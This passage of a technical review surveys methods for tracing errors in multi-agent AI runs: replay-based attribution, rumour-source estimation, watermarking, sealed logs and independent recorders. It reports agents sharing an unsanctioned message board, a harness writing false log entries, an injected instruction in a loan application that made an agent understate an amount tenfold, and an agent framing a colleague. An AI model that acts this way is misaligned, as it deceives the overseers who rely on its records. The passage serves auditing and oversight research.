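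Prediction takes little compute and works on old logs, but a model that misjudges what caused a failure will probably misjudge what would have prevented it. In their work on coding agents, Wang and colleagues also inserted known faults into successful runs and had a language model read 1,354 of the resulting failures. The model included the right kind of fault among its candidates 98.7% of the time but named the exact step only 36.9% of the time. Part of the gap arose because the model often named the next message when a fault had removed something from the run. Counting a neighbouring step as correct raised the score to only 57.3%.

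#### CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches on runs of single agents. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow runs the corrected version if it can, for example by testing a corrected program, and otherwise has a model predict the outcome. A step counts as responsible if any of the three corrections turns failure into success. This rule would be risky where outcomes vary at random. If 20% of unchanged reruns succeeded, three corrections that had no effect would still make a step look responsible 49% of the time.

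CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

| Benchmark | Task | Repaired | How CausalFlow judged the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | Described as a prediction in one place and as execution in another |
| MBPP | Short programs | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | Execution |
| SealQA Hard | Questions requiring web searches | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | Prediction |
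| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions requiring web searches | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | Prediction |

At least 181 of the repairs therefore rest on a model's prediction. Bonagiri and colleagues checked a sample of these predicted repairs by hand and found that about 91% on SealQA Hard and 86% on MedBrowseComp were valid. Adjusting for the invalid ones lowers the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%, respectively.

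The model that proposed the corrections also saw the right answer but was told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the result by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp. Since the full repair rate on SealQA Hard was 21.9%, most of those repairs may have depended on the answer. On the programming tasks, where tests could check each correction, withholding the answer slightly improved the result.

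A method can repair many failures without finding their origin. On the programming tasks, Self-Refine, which has a model criticise and rewrite its own work, repaired 80.3% of failures, almost twice CausalFlow's rate. But it made larger changes, and it made them without first finding a responsible step.

#### REFLECT and SymTrace

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to improve the diagnosis. The method picks a suspicious step, replays the run with a correction designed for that diagnosis, and then reconsiders the attribution based on whether the outcome changed. On all four benchmarks tested, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to examine the runs. The largest gains were in runs with structured tool calls.

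According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT adds a repair message to the recorded conversation and reruns the agent. Its experiments include placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step. These controls are useful because a helpful message might fix a run wherever it appears, and a success would then be weak evidence that the error began at the chosen step. However, Lin and colleagues don't report how closely their replays match the original runs when nothing is changed.

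In the SymTrace study of agent teams, the best of three methods that restarted the whole task repaired 6.9% of failures within three attempts. A single correction at a suspicious step, with everything before it held fixed, repaired 20.1%. Canale and Soulis point out that some of those repairs may have been luck, because the study did not compare each correction with an unchanged replay from the same step.

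### EDGE: replay for types of error

Replaying many runs can also show which types of error tend to cause others. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph whose nodes are types of error, such as formatting errors or failures to keep track of context. It uses two benchmarks that label several errors in each run. TRAIL gives each error's type and location, while MAST gives only the types, so the researchers had a language model add the locations.

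EDGE first looks for pairs of types, *A* and *B*, that meet two conditions. *A* must usually appear before *B*, and *B* must be more common in runs that contain *A*:

order(*A*, *B*) = share of runs containing both in which *A* appears first

increase(*A*, *B*) = P(*B* | *A*) − P(*B* | no *A*).

Runs in which both appear at the same step don't count towards the order. If both scores exceed a threshold and enough runs contain the pair, EDGE draws an arrow from *A* to *B* with weight

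*w* = √(order × increase).

Suppose formatting errors come first in 80% of the runs that contain both formatting and context errors. Suppose also that context errors occur in 50% of runs with formatting errors and 30% of runs without them. The weight is then √(0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3)) = 0.4.

Such a pattern doesn't prove that one error causes the other, since difficult tasks might produce both. EDGE also removes arrows that add little to a statistical model of the data, using a method from research on how cancers progress. It then tests the remaining arrows by replay:

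1. It selects runs in which *A* appeared before *B*.
2. A language model rewrites the step where *A* first appeared, to remove the error.
3. The agent's later reasoning continues from the corrected step, with all tool outputs held at their original values.
4. One model checks that *A* is gone. If it is, another checks whether *B* still appears.

The measured effect is the share of successfully corrected runs in which *B* disappeared. EDGE keeps the arrow if this share exceeds a threshold. Hou and colleagues compared the validated graph for TRAIL with a random graph of matching size that had 12 arrows, so the validated graph probably has about 12 as well. One of its arrows runs from formatting errors to failures in handling context. In MAST, an arrow runs from actions that don't match the agent's reasoning to ending the task too early.

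Because these replays hold the tool outputs fixed, they measure how an error spreads through an agent's reasoning, but not how it spreads by leading to different search results or file changes. EDGE's effect formula also doesn't compare the corrected replays with unchanged ones, so it might sometimes count *B* disappearing by chance as an effect of the correction.

#### Detection results

To find errors in a run, EDGE combines the validated arrows with other arrows whose weight is high enough. A language model reads the run and lists the errors it finds. EDGE looks up which other types of error those tend to lead to, and the model reads the run again to check for them. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for identifying types of error without and with EDGE. The two TRAIL columns cover general assistant tasks (GAIA) and software repairs (SWE-Bench).

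| Model | TRAIL, GAIA | TRAIL, SWE-Bench | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5 → 42.1 | 26.7 → 39.0 | 35.0 → 41.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 → 30.3 | 8.7 → 21.9 | 24.4 → 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7 → 28.3 | 16.7 → 26.5 | 22.9 → 30.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 25.8 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 30.1 | 17.8 → 27.2 |

EDGE usually helped models recognise more types of error, but it was less reliable in helping them locate errors. With EDGE, Gemini 2.5 Pro's location accuracy fell from 35.7% to 30.2% on the GAIA runs but rose from 6.4% to 16.6% on the SWE-Bench runs.

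The random graph tests whether any list of possible connections would have helped as much. On the GAIA runs, EDGE's combined graph beat the random graph on F1 for four of five open-weight models. It also beat the validated arrows alone for four of the five, so using only the arrows with the best causal evidence usually made detection worse.

Hou and colleagues built the main graphs from the same runs they used for testing, so they repeated the experiment with separate runs for building and testing, using two models. EDGE still improved F1 in all four comparisons, by 2.4 and 8.4 points on TRAIL, where the test had only 25 runs, and by 1.9 and 12.4 points on MAST.

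#### What a graph of error types can't show

An arrow in EDGE describes a tendency across many runs, so it can't establish what happened in a particular run. An arrow from "misread source" to "false verification" would match the errors of the Reader and the Checker. But if several agents had misread something, the graph would not show whose mistake reached the Checker, because it has only one node for each type of error.

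The Checker might also approve every figure it receives. Replaying this run with a corrected s2 would help test this. If the Checker still wrote "verified" without opening the report, its failure to check the figure would not have depended on the Reader's mistake.

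## Tracing with missing or untrustworthy records

A replay needs a record complete enough to restore the run, and a backward search needs links between the steps. Investigators often have less. The log may cover only some of the agents, it may be lost so that only the final text remains, copied into an email, or the only record may come from the software under investigation.

### Working from the network alone

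Suppose an investigator knows which agents exchange messages and which of them now hold a false claim, but has no record of the messages or when they were sent. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, studied this problem for rumours and computer viruses. In their model, one node starts the rumour, and every node that has it passes it to each neighbour after a random delay and never drops it.

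Their estimator counts the orders in which the rumour could have reached the nodes that hold it. Take five agents that all hold the claim. A exchanges messages with B and C, and B also exchanges messages with D and E. If A started the claim, B must have received it before D and E did, which leaves eight possible orders. For a network without loops, the number of orders that start at *v* is

*R*(*v*) = *N*! / ∏ᵤ *T*ᵤ.

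Here *N* is the number of nodes that hold the rumour, and the product covers all of them. *T*ᵤ is the number of nodes that a rumour from *v* can reach only through *u*, including *u* itself. When *v* is A, *T* is 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for each of the others, so *R* = 120/15 = 8.

| Possible source | Orders | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 29% |
| B | 12 | 43% |
| C | 2 | 7% |
| D | 3 | 11% |
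| E | 3 | 11% |

If every node in the wider network has the same number of neighbours, all the orders are equally likely, and each agent's share is the probability that it was the source. B is then the best guess, but it is wrong 57% of the time.

Waiting for the rumour to spread further doesn't solve the problem. On a line, the estimator picks the middle of the stretch that holds the rumour, which is right only if the rumour travelled equally far in both directions. The chance of that is 25% when 11 nodes hold the rumour and 8% when 101 do, and it keeps falling towards zero. The estimator does better on regular trees, which have no loops and where every node has the same number of neighbours. Shah and Zaman proved that with three neighbours per node, the chance of picking the true source settles at exactly 1/4. A formula in their later paper, *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (2011),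 gives about 27% for four neighbours and approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, as the number of neighbours grows.

No method can find the source more than 50% of the time on these trees, because once the rumour has reached a second node, nothing in the network distinguishes the sender from the receiver. A log would remove this ambiguity even if it recorded only the direction of each first delivery. In a one-way chain of agents, for example, the source is the first agent that holds the claim, whereas on a line with unknown directions it is almost impossible to find.

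Wrong guesses tend to be close to the true source. On regular trees, the source is very likely within three links of the estimator's choice, according to *On the Distance Between the Rumor Source and Its Optimal Estimate* (2019). That could greatly narrow the search in a network of thousands, but in a team of six agents, three links may reach every agent. Using the agents' jobs to list suspects beforehand may help more. *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects* (2013) shows that such a list improves the odds of finding the source, and that a given number of suspects is hardest to tell apart when they are all connected to one another.

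#### What a partial log adds

Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli (2012), in *Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks*, placed observers at some of a network's nodes. Each observer recorded which neighbour delivered the information and when. The table gives the share of nodes that had to have observers for the source to be found 90% of the time in simulated networks of 100 nodes.

| Network | Observers at the best-connected nodes | Observers at random nodes |
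|---|---|---|
| Apollonian (a few very large hubs) | 4% | 25% |
| Barabási–Albert (some large hubs) | 18% | 41% |
| Erdős–Rényi (random links), two versions | 32% and 34% | 44% and 49% |

A developer who can't log everything should therefore log the orchestrator first, or whichever agent exchanges messages with the most others. Using the method also requires knowing how long messages usually take. The method becomes more accurate when the same source starts several rumours, because the random delays average out, so an agent that makes repeated mistakes is easier to find than one that makes a single mistake.

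#### Where agents differ from rumour-spreaders

These results depend on the rumour staying recognisable. In the market-report run, a search for agents that hold "42 million" might miss the Analyst, which turned that figure into a forecast, and so leave a gap in one of the paths. An agent that corrected the claim would look as if it had never received it. Agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake separately, but the estimator is designed for a single source and would place it somewhere between them.

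The network's structure can also make the source hard to identify. If six agents share one conversation, each can reach all the others directly, so all six get the same score and the estimator can't distinguish them. More generally, agents often send messages in loops. Methods designed for trees usually handle loops by choosing one tree of links and ignoring the rest, but O'Connor, Jess and colleagues warn in *Observer-Based Source Localization in Tree Infection Networks via Laplace Transforms* (2025) that this simplification may not be well defined.

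### Recovering the contributors from the final text

An investigator who has only a finished document can sometimes work out which agent wrote each passage, if the developers prepared for it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give every agent a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it might choose next. The changes don't noticeably affect the meaning, but together they form a statistical pattern over a long passage.

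The auditor holds a list of every agent's key. Software moves a 64-token window through the text and measures how well the words fit each key. It marks a boundary wherever the best-fitting key changes, then assigns each passage to an agent.

In tests with four to six agents, the method credited 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models that judged authorship from the text alone got less than 33% right. The method did not significantly change the agents' scores on arithmetic and school mathematics. Translating the text into French and back lowered attribution accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, but going through Chinese lowered it by more than five, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text.

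Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and tried to find the agent responsible for each failure. Three standard prompting methods had an agent accuracy of at most 4% without the hidden patterns and 22% to 24% with them. The first figure is low largely because the methods had to name an agent from logs that no longer contained the names. With the names in place, the same methods scored 35% to 54%. Step accuracy rose by only one to four points.

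The method identifies which agent worded a passage, which may not be the agent that supplied the claim in it. If the Writer composed the whole market report, every sentence would carry the Writer's pattern, including the one with the Reader's wrong figure. The Checker's "verified" is far too short to carry a reliable pattern. The software can recover the order of the agents' passages, but that order doesn't show which agent drew on which. The method also relies on the agents cooperating, and Nian and colleagues did not test it against attempts to forge or erase the patterns.

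### Channels outside the log

An accurate log can still miss a channel that nobody planned for. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared an unsanctioned message board. If the log covers only messages, a trace can also miss errors that pass through ordinary shared files.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps with an auditing system of the same name, which scores each agent's responsibility for a failure from 0 to 1. When 31% of the coordination between simulated agents went unrecorded, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. However, in 1,200 simulated cases, the system never assigned too much responsibility to the agents that were still visible.

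That is reassuring only if the system, like Audita, blames agents solely on the evidence of verified messages. An investigator who takes a missing arrow as evidence that no message was sent can easily blame the wrong agent. Suppose the Reader had passed the incorrect figure of 42 million to the Checker through an unlogged file. Without the arrow s2→s4, the Checker might seem to have confirmed the figure independently when it had only copied it.

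Unexplained content in an agent's output can reveal a gap in the records. An unusual figure that appears in none of the agent's recorded inputs may have come through an unlogged channel, though the model may also have made it up. Developers can close channels instead of trying to log them all, for example by blocking every network connection except the one that passes through the recorder.

When the agents belong to different organisations, each may keep its log private. An investigator may then be unable to trace an error past the message that crossed between them. If the sender signed that message and the receiver signed a receipt, neither can deny the exchange. These signatures show which organisation the error came from, but finding the agent responsible still requires that organisation's log. The hidden patterns of Nian and colleagues could help, since the auditor needs the agents' keys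 but not their private records.

### Sealing the log

Even a complete log is little use if someone can quietly rewrite it. In their survey of provenance research, Wang and colleagues found that few systems report any protection against this. The basic tool is a hash chain. Each log entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

If someone later changes "42 million" to "4.2 million" in the second entry, *h*₂ changes, and so do all the hashes after it. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute them. The writer therefore signs the hashes with a secret key or gives the latest hash to someone else. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature without being able to produce one.

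A sealed log proves that nobody without the key altered the entries after the software wrote them, but the entries could still have been false from the start.

#### Janus

Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, built a sealed log for agents that can take actions such as paying out money. If software crashes after acting but before writing to an ordinary log, the log may lack the most important entry. Janus saves the proposed action and the decision to allow it before letting the action go ahead. The version for ordinary Python programs relies on the program not to carry out actions that Janus refuses.

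Arslan stopped the software at 144 points in one set of tests and 81 in another, and each time the work resumed and ended as it would have without the interruption. Checking a log of 100 million entries took 254.5 seconds on a laptop. Under light load, Janus added a median of 5.4 milliseconds to each step, but with 256 simultaneous requests the delay rose to 66 milliseconds, over the target of 25.

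A lending experiment showed that a sealed log can still contain wrong figures. One agent read loan applications and declared the amount requested, and a fixed rule refused any loan above €5,000. To test the rule on its own, Arslan replaced the approving agent with one that approved everything. Janus refused every loan declared above the limit, 20 in the first run and 21 in the second. But it also paid four loans in the first run and three in the second whose declared amounts the applications did not support. In one case, an instruction hidden in the application had led the agent to declare €4,000 instead of the correct €40,000. As with the Reader's misreading, the figure was wrong by a factor of ten, and the log preserved it unchanged.

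Arslan also found that a log could pass its audit when each entry was valid by itself but the entries didn't belong together. A person approved a payment of 100, the agent changed the amount to 1,000,000, and Janus applied the approval to the new amount. Janus now ties every approval to the exact proposal, but anyone who holds the log's signing key can still write a consistent false history.

#### Audita

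In Audita, agents sign their messages, so the log's keeper can't forge a message from another agent. Each message also lists the earlier messages it acts on, and the log includes delivery receipts. If someone deletes a message, the references and receipts that point to it still show that it is missing. At regular intervals, the system computes one signed hash for all new messages and gives it to every party.

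Du and Chen attacked this record and an unsigned copy of it in simulated incidents.

| Attack | Signed record | Unsigned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Add forged messages | Verdict unchanged | Innocent agent blamed in all 450 tests |
| Delete messages | Every deletion detected; true responsibility within the reported range in all 450 tests | – |

Audita reports a range because a missing message may or may not have mattered, and deleting a message widens that range. These results mostly confirm that the software works as designed, since it discards any message whose signature fails verification.

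A dishonest agent with a valid key is harder to deal with. It can sign a false list of sources, although the signature shows who made the false statement. It can also frame another agent without lying. Suppose an agent behaves well unless it sees a message from a certain colleague, in which case it issues a harmful command and cites that message. The harm would not occur in a replay without that message, so the colleague would correctly appear as a cause.

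Du and Chen staged attacks of this kind in 600 incidents, and the innocent agent became a full cause of the harm in every one. Audita never found it at fault, because Audita assigns fault only if the agent also broke a rule for its role. But this makes the verdict depend heavily on the rules. When the researchers changed only the rules, the verdict changed in 69.8% of cases.

All of this assumes that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a key.

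### Who writes the log

In most systems, the only account of a run comes from the harness, the software that calls tools for an agent and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had no protection for the record, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote and could add to but not change.

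To test whether a hash chain would help, the researchers added one to the log of aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false entries. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the entries were already false when aider hashed them.

Logs can also be misleading when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, the bug-fixing agent in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. It left out rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The logs look complete, so an investigator would not know that the model had first tried something else.

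#### An independent recorder

Dai and colleagues built a second recorder outside the harness that saves every request to the model, every reply, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. A program then compares this record with the harness's log to find events missing from the log, as well as log entries that may be invented because they have no match in the record.

The researchers then made one small change to each of many logs, such as removing an entry or reporting a failed test as passed. Language models and people read one set of these logs without the ledger. The program checked another set, from runs with GPT-5.5, against the ledger, using rules the researchers had fixed before the runs.

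| Who or what checked the log | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The program also reported SWE-agent's missing replies in 15 of the unaltered logs, but those were real gaps. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The researchers then added exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately write.

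The three models that read the logs named the software fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs. They were much worse at judging their evidence, and overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share that rested on more than the agent's own words. An investigator who asks a model to find the origin of an error may therefore get a correct answer with a misleading account of how well the log supports it.

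The ledger can also be wrong. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness change "failed" to "passed" in test results before the model saw them, so the record of the model's traffic contained the same false results as the log. The recorder detected the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed, but only because it had separately saved the test program's exit code. Whoever runs the recorder could also rewrite the ledger, so the researchers compared it with the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched exactly.

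The experiments covered single coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the comparison would work for a large team over a long run. In the market-report run, the ledger would contain "42 million" and "verified", as the log does, because the agents wrote those words. But it would also contain every tool call and file access, and none would show the Checker opening the sales report.

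## How accurate tracing is and how much the graph adds

Most published accuracy figures for tracing methods come from the Who&When benchmark. They rarely show how much of the accuracy comes from the graph, because the tests also differ in which language model and which part of the benchmark they use, and in whether the method receives the correct answer to the agents' task. The table gives step accuracy from tests where the method did not receive the correct answer.

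| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated logs | Hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | GPT-4o | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Whole log in one prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF | Claude Opus 5 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5 without a graph raised accuracy on the generated logs by about 30 points. A current model given those logs alone does about as well as CHIEF. EMFA's gain looks much larger because Liao and colleagues compare it with GPT-4o reading the same logs.

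A newer model doesn't always help a graph method. CHIEF scored 10 points lower on the hand-crafted logs with Claude Opus 5 than in its published result with DeepSeek-V3.2, a difference of six runs out of 58. Other researchers got the Claude result by running CHIEF's released code, so the gap may reflect the setup as well as the model.

Scores on one part of the benchmark also shouldn't be compared directly with scores on the whole. Deng and colleagues report 52.7% for DeFA over all 184 logs. This is the best overall score of the three methods, since pooling the results from the two parts gives about 47% for Adaptive Influence Graphs and about 45% for EMFA. The higher figure of 55.2% for Adaptive Influence Graphs covers only one part. DeFA's advantage may come partly from its model, GLM-5.2.

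Giving a tracing method the task's correct answer has an inconsistent effect on its accuracy. With the answer, CHIEF's accuracy on the generated logs rose from 45.6% to 52.0%, while Adaptive Influence Graphs' accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.0%. That fall is only four runs and could be chance. GraphTracer did much worse on its own test set without the answer.

### Adaptive Influence Graphs

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* divides the work between a builder, which turns the log into a graph, and a reader, which uses the graph to find the error. Both are language models with tools.

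The builder starts with an empty graph and adds, changes or deletes nodes and links as it learns more about the log. It can get an overview of the log, open individual steps and search the text. Each node covers a single action, which may be one message or several consecutive messages by the same agent. The builder decides for each log where one action ends and the next begins.

The graph has four types of node: the task, a turn that coordinates other agents, a turn that does the work, and the final answer. For each working turn, the builder records what the agent received, what it produced, and whether the agent wrote that output itself or passed on another agent's.

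The builder then adds inheritance links, but only where a later action reused part of an earlier one in a way connected with the failure. It notes on each link what the later action inherited and how that went wrong. A program checks that the graph is connected, has no loops, and has one start and one end. A critic model compares the graph with the log, and another model corrects any problems, for up to three rounds.

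The reader starts at a suspicious node and follows the inheritance links backwards. It may move the blame to an earlier node only if the current node's output in the log contains the error described on the link. It stops when no incoming link explains the failure, then names the exact step.

In the market-report run, the Checker approves the 42 million it received in its message, so the diagnosing model would move the blame from s4 to s2. It would stop there because the Reader agent introduced the misreading rather than inheriting it from s1. If the builder had wrongly added a link from s1, the model could reject it by checking the search result, which shows 4.2 million. This check requires a log that includes tool results.

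One of the paper's examples shows how much judgement the graph leaves to the reader. A team had to count the physics articles from January 2020 that were available in the "ps" file format. At step 1, an agent wrote a program that looked for the letters "ps" in each article's web address, which does not give the format. The program found none at step 2, and an agent accepted the zero at step 3. The inheritance links 1→2 and 2→3 lead back to the faulty program. But the builder also linked step 0 to step 3, because the first message already contained an earlier answer of zero. The reader has to decide which link better explains why the agent stopped checking.

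#### What each part adds

The paper tests five ways of presenting the generated logs to Claude Opus 5. Its simple influence graph is built by grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, then adding summaries and inheritance links in a single pass.

| What the diagnosing model received | Step accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Log with each agent's consecutive steps grouped | 48.8% | 63.2% |
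| Simple influence graph | 52.0% | 70.4% |
| Adaptive graph, flattened into one prompt | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Adaptive graph that the reader can explore | 55.2% | 71.2% |

Claude's content filter blocked one log, which left 125. The total improvement in step accuracy, from 46.4% to 55.2%, is therefore 11 more runs with the correct step identified. The flattened adaptive graph had two fewer correct runs than the simple graph, so the more elaborate graph helped only when the reader could move around in it and open steps to check them.

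The experiment did not test the same reader exploring the raw log without a graph, so the last gain of 4.8 points could come partly from the freedom to reopen steps.

The graph also contains much of the diagnosis. Its links describe what went wrong in each inherited error, and the builder can flag a node whose output fell short of its instructions. In 61.3% of test runs with Claude Sonnet 4, the reader's final answer was the first step it opened. It relied on the graph alone, without opening the log, in only 1.6% of runs. The reader may partly be checking the builder's diagnosis, which could help even if the graph were only a list of suspect steps.

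Other models gained much more in total, but mostly from the simplest change.

| Model | Raw log | Grouped log | Simple graph | Adaptive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.8% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 53.2% |

Grouping accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement for both models, even though it adds no information about which message an agent used. This is probably because models often find the right message but give the wrong step number. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the raw log and named the wrong step, it still named the right agent 76% of the time.

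Results from Deng and colleagues suggest the same. When GLM-5.2 read each Who&When log in a single prompt, it named the exact step in 17.9% of runs and came within one step in 46.7%. DeFA scored 52.7% and 57.1%. Its lead over plain reading shrinks from 35 percentage points to 10 if an answer one step away counts as correct. Some of these near misses may be real confusion between, for example, the agent that wrote a program and the one that ran it. But a method that only helped a model count steps would also score much higher on exact accuracy.

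The adaptive graph helped most when the labelled step was at position 5 or later, where Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 10.8% with the raw log to 40.5% with the graph. This gain again includes the benefit of grouping.

#### Hand-crafted logs

The results on the longer, hand-crafted logs are weaker. Adaptive Influence Graphs with Claude Opus 5 found the labelled step in 17 of 58 runs (29.3%). The same model found 13 when it read the raw log and 15 when it judged the log one step at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 also found 17, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.6 found 14 each. EMFA found 19 with GPT-4o. Adaptive Influence Graphs with Claude Opus 5 named the correct agent in 63.8% of runs, below CHIEF's published 72.4%.

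The five-way comparison covers only the short generated logs, so it doesn't show how much each part adds in long runs, where a graph should help most. The paper also reports that 84.0% of its answers on the generated logs fell within three steps of the label, but that window can cover most or all of a log that short.

### DeFA with and without its links

Deng and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the links. After DeFA builds its dependency graph, a language model lists events that may have violated the task's requirements. It then traces where each problem came from and how later steps handled it. This produces a second graph, the failure propagation graph, which can add steps to the list. Finally, a model compares the listed steps and judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

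The researchers removed parts of this process and tested each version on all 184 Who&When logs with GLM-5.2.

| Version | Labelled step on the list | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full DeFA | 83.2% | 52.7% |
| Same list, but no propagation links | 83.2% | 40.2% |
| No failure propagation graph | 78.8% | 40.8% |
| No dependency graph | 77.7% | 42.4% |
| Neither graph | 73.4% | 36.4% |
| Long logs not split into segments | 75.0% | 44.6% |

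In the second row, the final model saw the same candidate steps and their text, but without the links. The labelled step was available just as often, but the model chose correctly in 23 fewer runs. This is the best evidence among these studies that tracing helps a model choose between candidate steps as well as find them.

The test still doesn't show that the links have to connect the right steps, because the researchers removed each link together with its explanation of how an earlier result affected a later one. An explanation such as "the count relied on a misread table" might help the model even if the link pointed to the wrong step. Keeping the explanations and shuffling the connections would test this, but none of the five reduced versions does so.

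DeFA had higher exact step accuracy than the seven other methods with each of three models. It scored 52.7% with GLM-5.2, compared with 43.5% for the next-best method, 50.0% compared with 42.4% with Qwen3.8-Max, and 48.9% compared with 39.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With GLM-5.2, the gain required few extra model calls, as DeFA averaged 8.7 per log and the next-best method averaged 6.9.

DeFA was still much less accurate on long logs. It found the labelled step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps but in only 17.2% (five of 29) of those with 33 to 130. The competing methods did even worse on the longer logs, and a random guess would almost always be wrong. But an engineer who relied on DeFA's answer for a log that long would usually start in the wrong place.

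### Who&When Pro

On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, DeFA with the same model reached 80.3%. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs with text, images or video, based on tasks from 26 existing benchmarks. Liu and colleagues did not collect failures and ask people to explain them. They made each failure from a success:

1. They took a run in which the agents had completed the task.
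2. They replayed it exactly up to a chosen step.
3. They inserted a controlled error at that step.
4. They kept the run only if it now failed.

The label is the step with the inserted error. *ReCast* (2026) uses the benchmark to train and test a method for finding faulty steps, and reports that the benchmark has 18 types of error across 15 agent frameworks, including single agents and teams.

This design makes the labels much more reliable than an expert's guess about what a correction would have done, because the original run contains the correct step and succeeded. Some labels could still be wrong, since agents can act differently each time. If they sometimes fail from the chosen step without an inserted error, keeping only failed runs would also keep a few that failed for another reason.

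DeFA's higher score mostly means that these runs are easier, as the results with GLM-5.2 show.

| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Best competing method | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

Plain reading improved by 52 points and DeFA by 28. This cut DeFA's lead from 35 points to 11, so tracing added much less than before.

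Several features of the benchmark could explain this. Everything before the inserted error comes from a successful run, so a reader can simply look for the first serious mistake, whereas natural failures can contain several independent errors. The inserted error may also stand out from the agents' usual way of writing, and the official scoring accepts more than one answer for some runs. Nobody has measured how much each of these matters, so DeFA's 80.3% is a poor guide to how it would perform on failures in a company's own agents.

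### How much position explains

A tracing method can also score well because errors tend to appear at predictable places in a benchmark. *AgentTrace* searches back through a graph and ranks the steps it finds without using a language model. Its ranking combines five groups of features, with these weights:

- position, such as how early the step came (0.70)
- structure, such as the number of links to and from the step (0.20)
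- content, such as the word "error" (0.05)
- flow, such as a change of agent (0.03)
- confidence, such as hedging words (0.02)

The test used 550 invented failures in runs of 8 to 15 steps. The procedure placed 60% of the faults at steps 2 and 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6, and 10% later.

| What the ranking used | Correct step ranked first |
|---|---|
| All five groups | 94.9% |
| Position and structure | 92.4% |
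| Position alone | 87.3% |
| Structure alone | 34.5% |
| GPT-4 reading the log, for comparison | 68.5% |

Graph structure appears to add little to tracing accuracy. Using it with position raises accuracy by 5 percentage points over position alone, and tracing with graph structure alone fails in about two thirds of cases. A company whose errors occur at different positions from those in the test data could not expect 94.9% accuracy.

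Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang, who wrote the paper, replies that the importance of position is not only a product of the benchmark. In many real systems, early decisions about the plan or about which agent gets the work shape everything that follows, so early mistakes should do more damage.

Other studies partly support this. Wang and colleagues also found that errors tended to enter early in real failed runs. In the generated Who&When logs, 57% of the labelled steps fall in the first third, but always naming the first step is right only about 16% of the time. Knowing that errors tend to come early narrows the search, but it isn't enough to locate a particular error with anything close to 87% accuracy.

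"Position" is also a misleading name for this group of features. The group averages four numbers: the step's place in the log counted from the start, its place counted from the end, its depth in the graph, and its distance in the graph from the visible error. Once the software scales them, the first two always add up to 1, so they don't affect the ranking. If the software follows the published formula, the ranking by position depends only on the two numbers from the graph, and in a simple chain those cancel out as well.

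Other results also fit poorly with a simple preference for early steps. A rule that always names the same step number could be right at most 60% of the time on this benchmark, and AgentTrace found 92.7% of the faults at step 7 or later. The graph may therefore contribute something to the 87.3%, but measuring how much would require rerunning the published code with the features separated.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, propose a general correction. They score three rules that don't read the log: always name the first step, the middle step or the last. They choose the best rule on half of the runs and measure it on the other half. A method's gain is then

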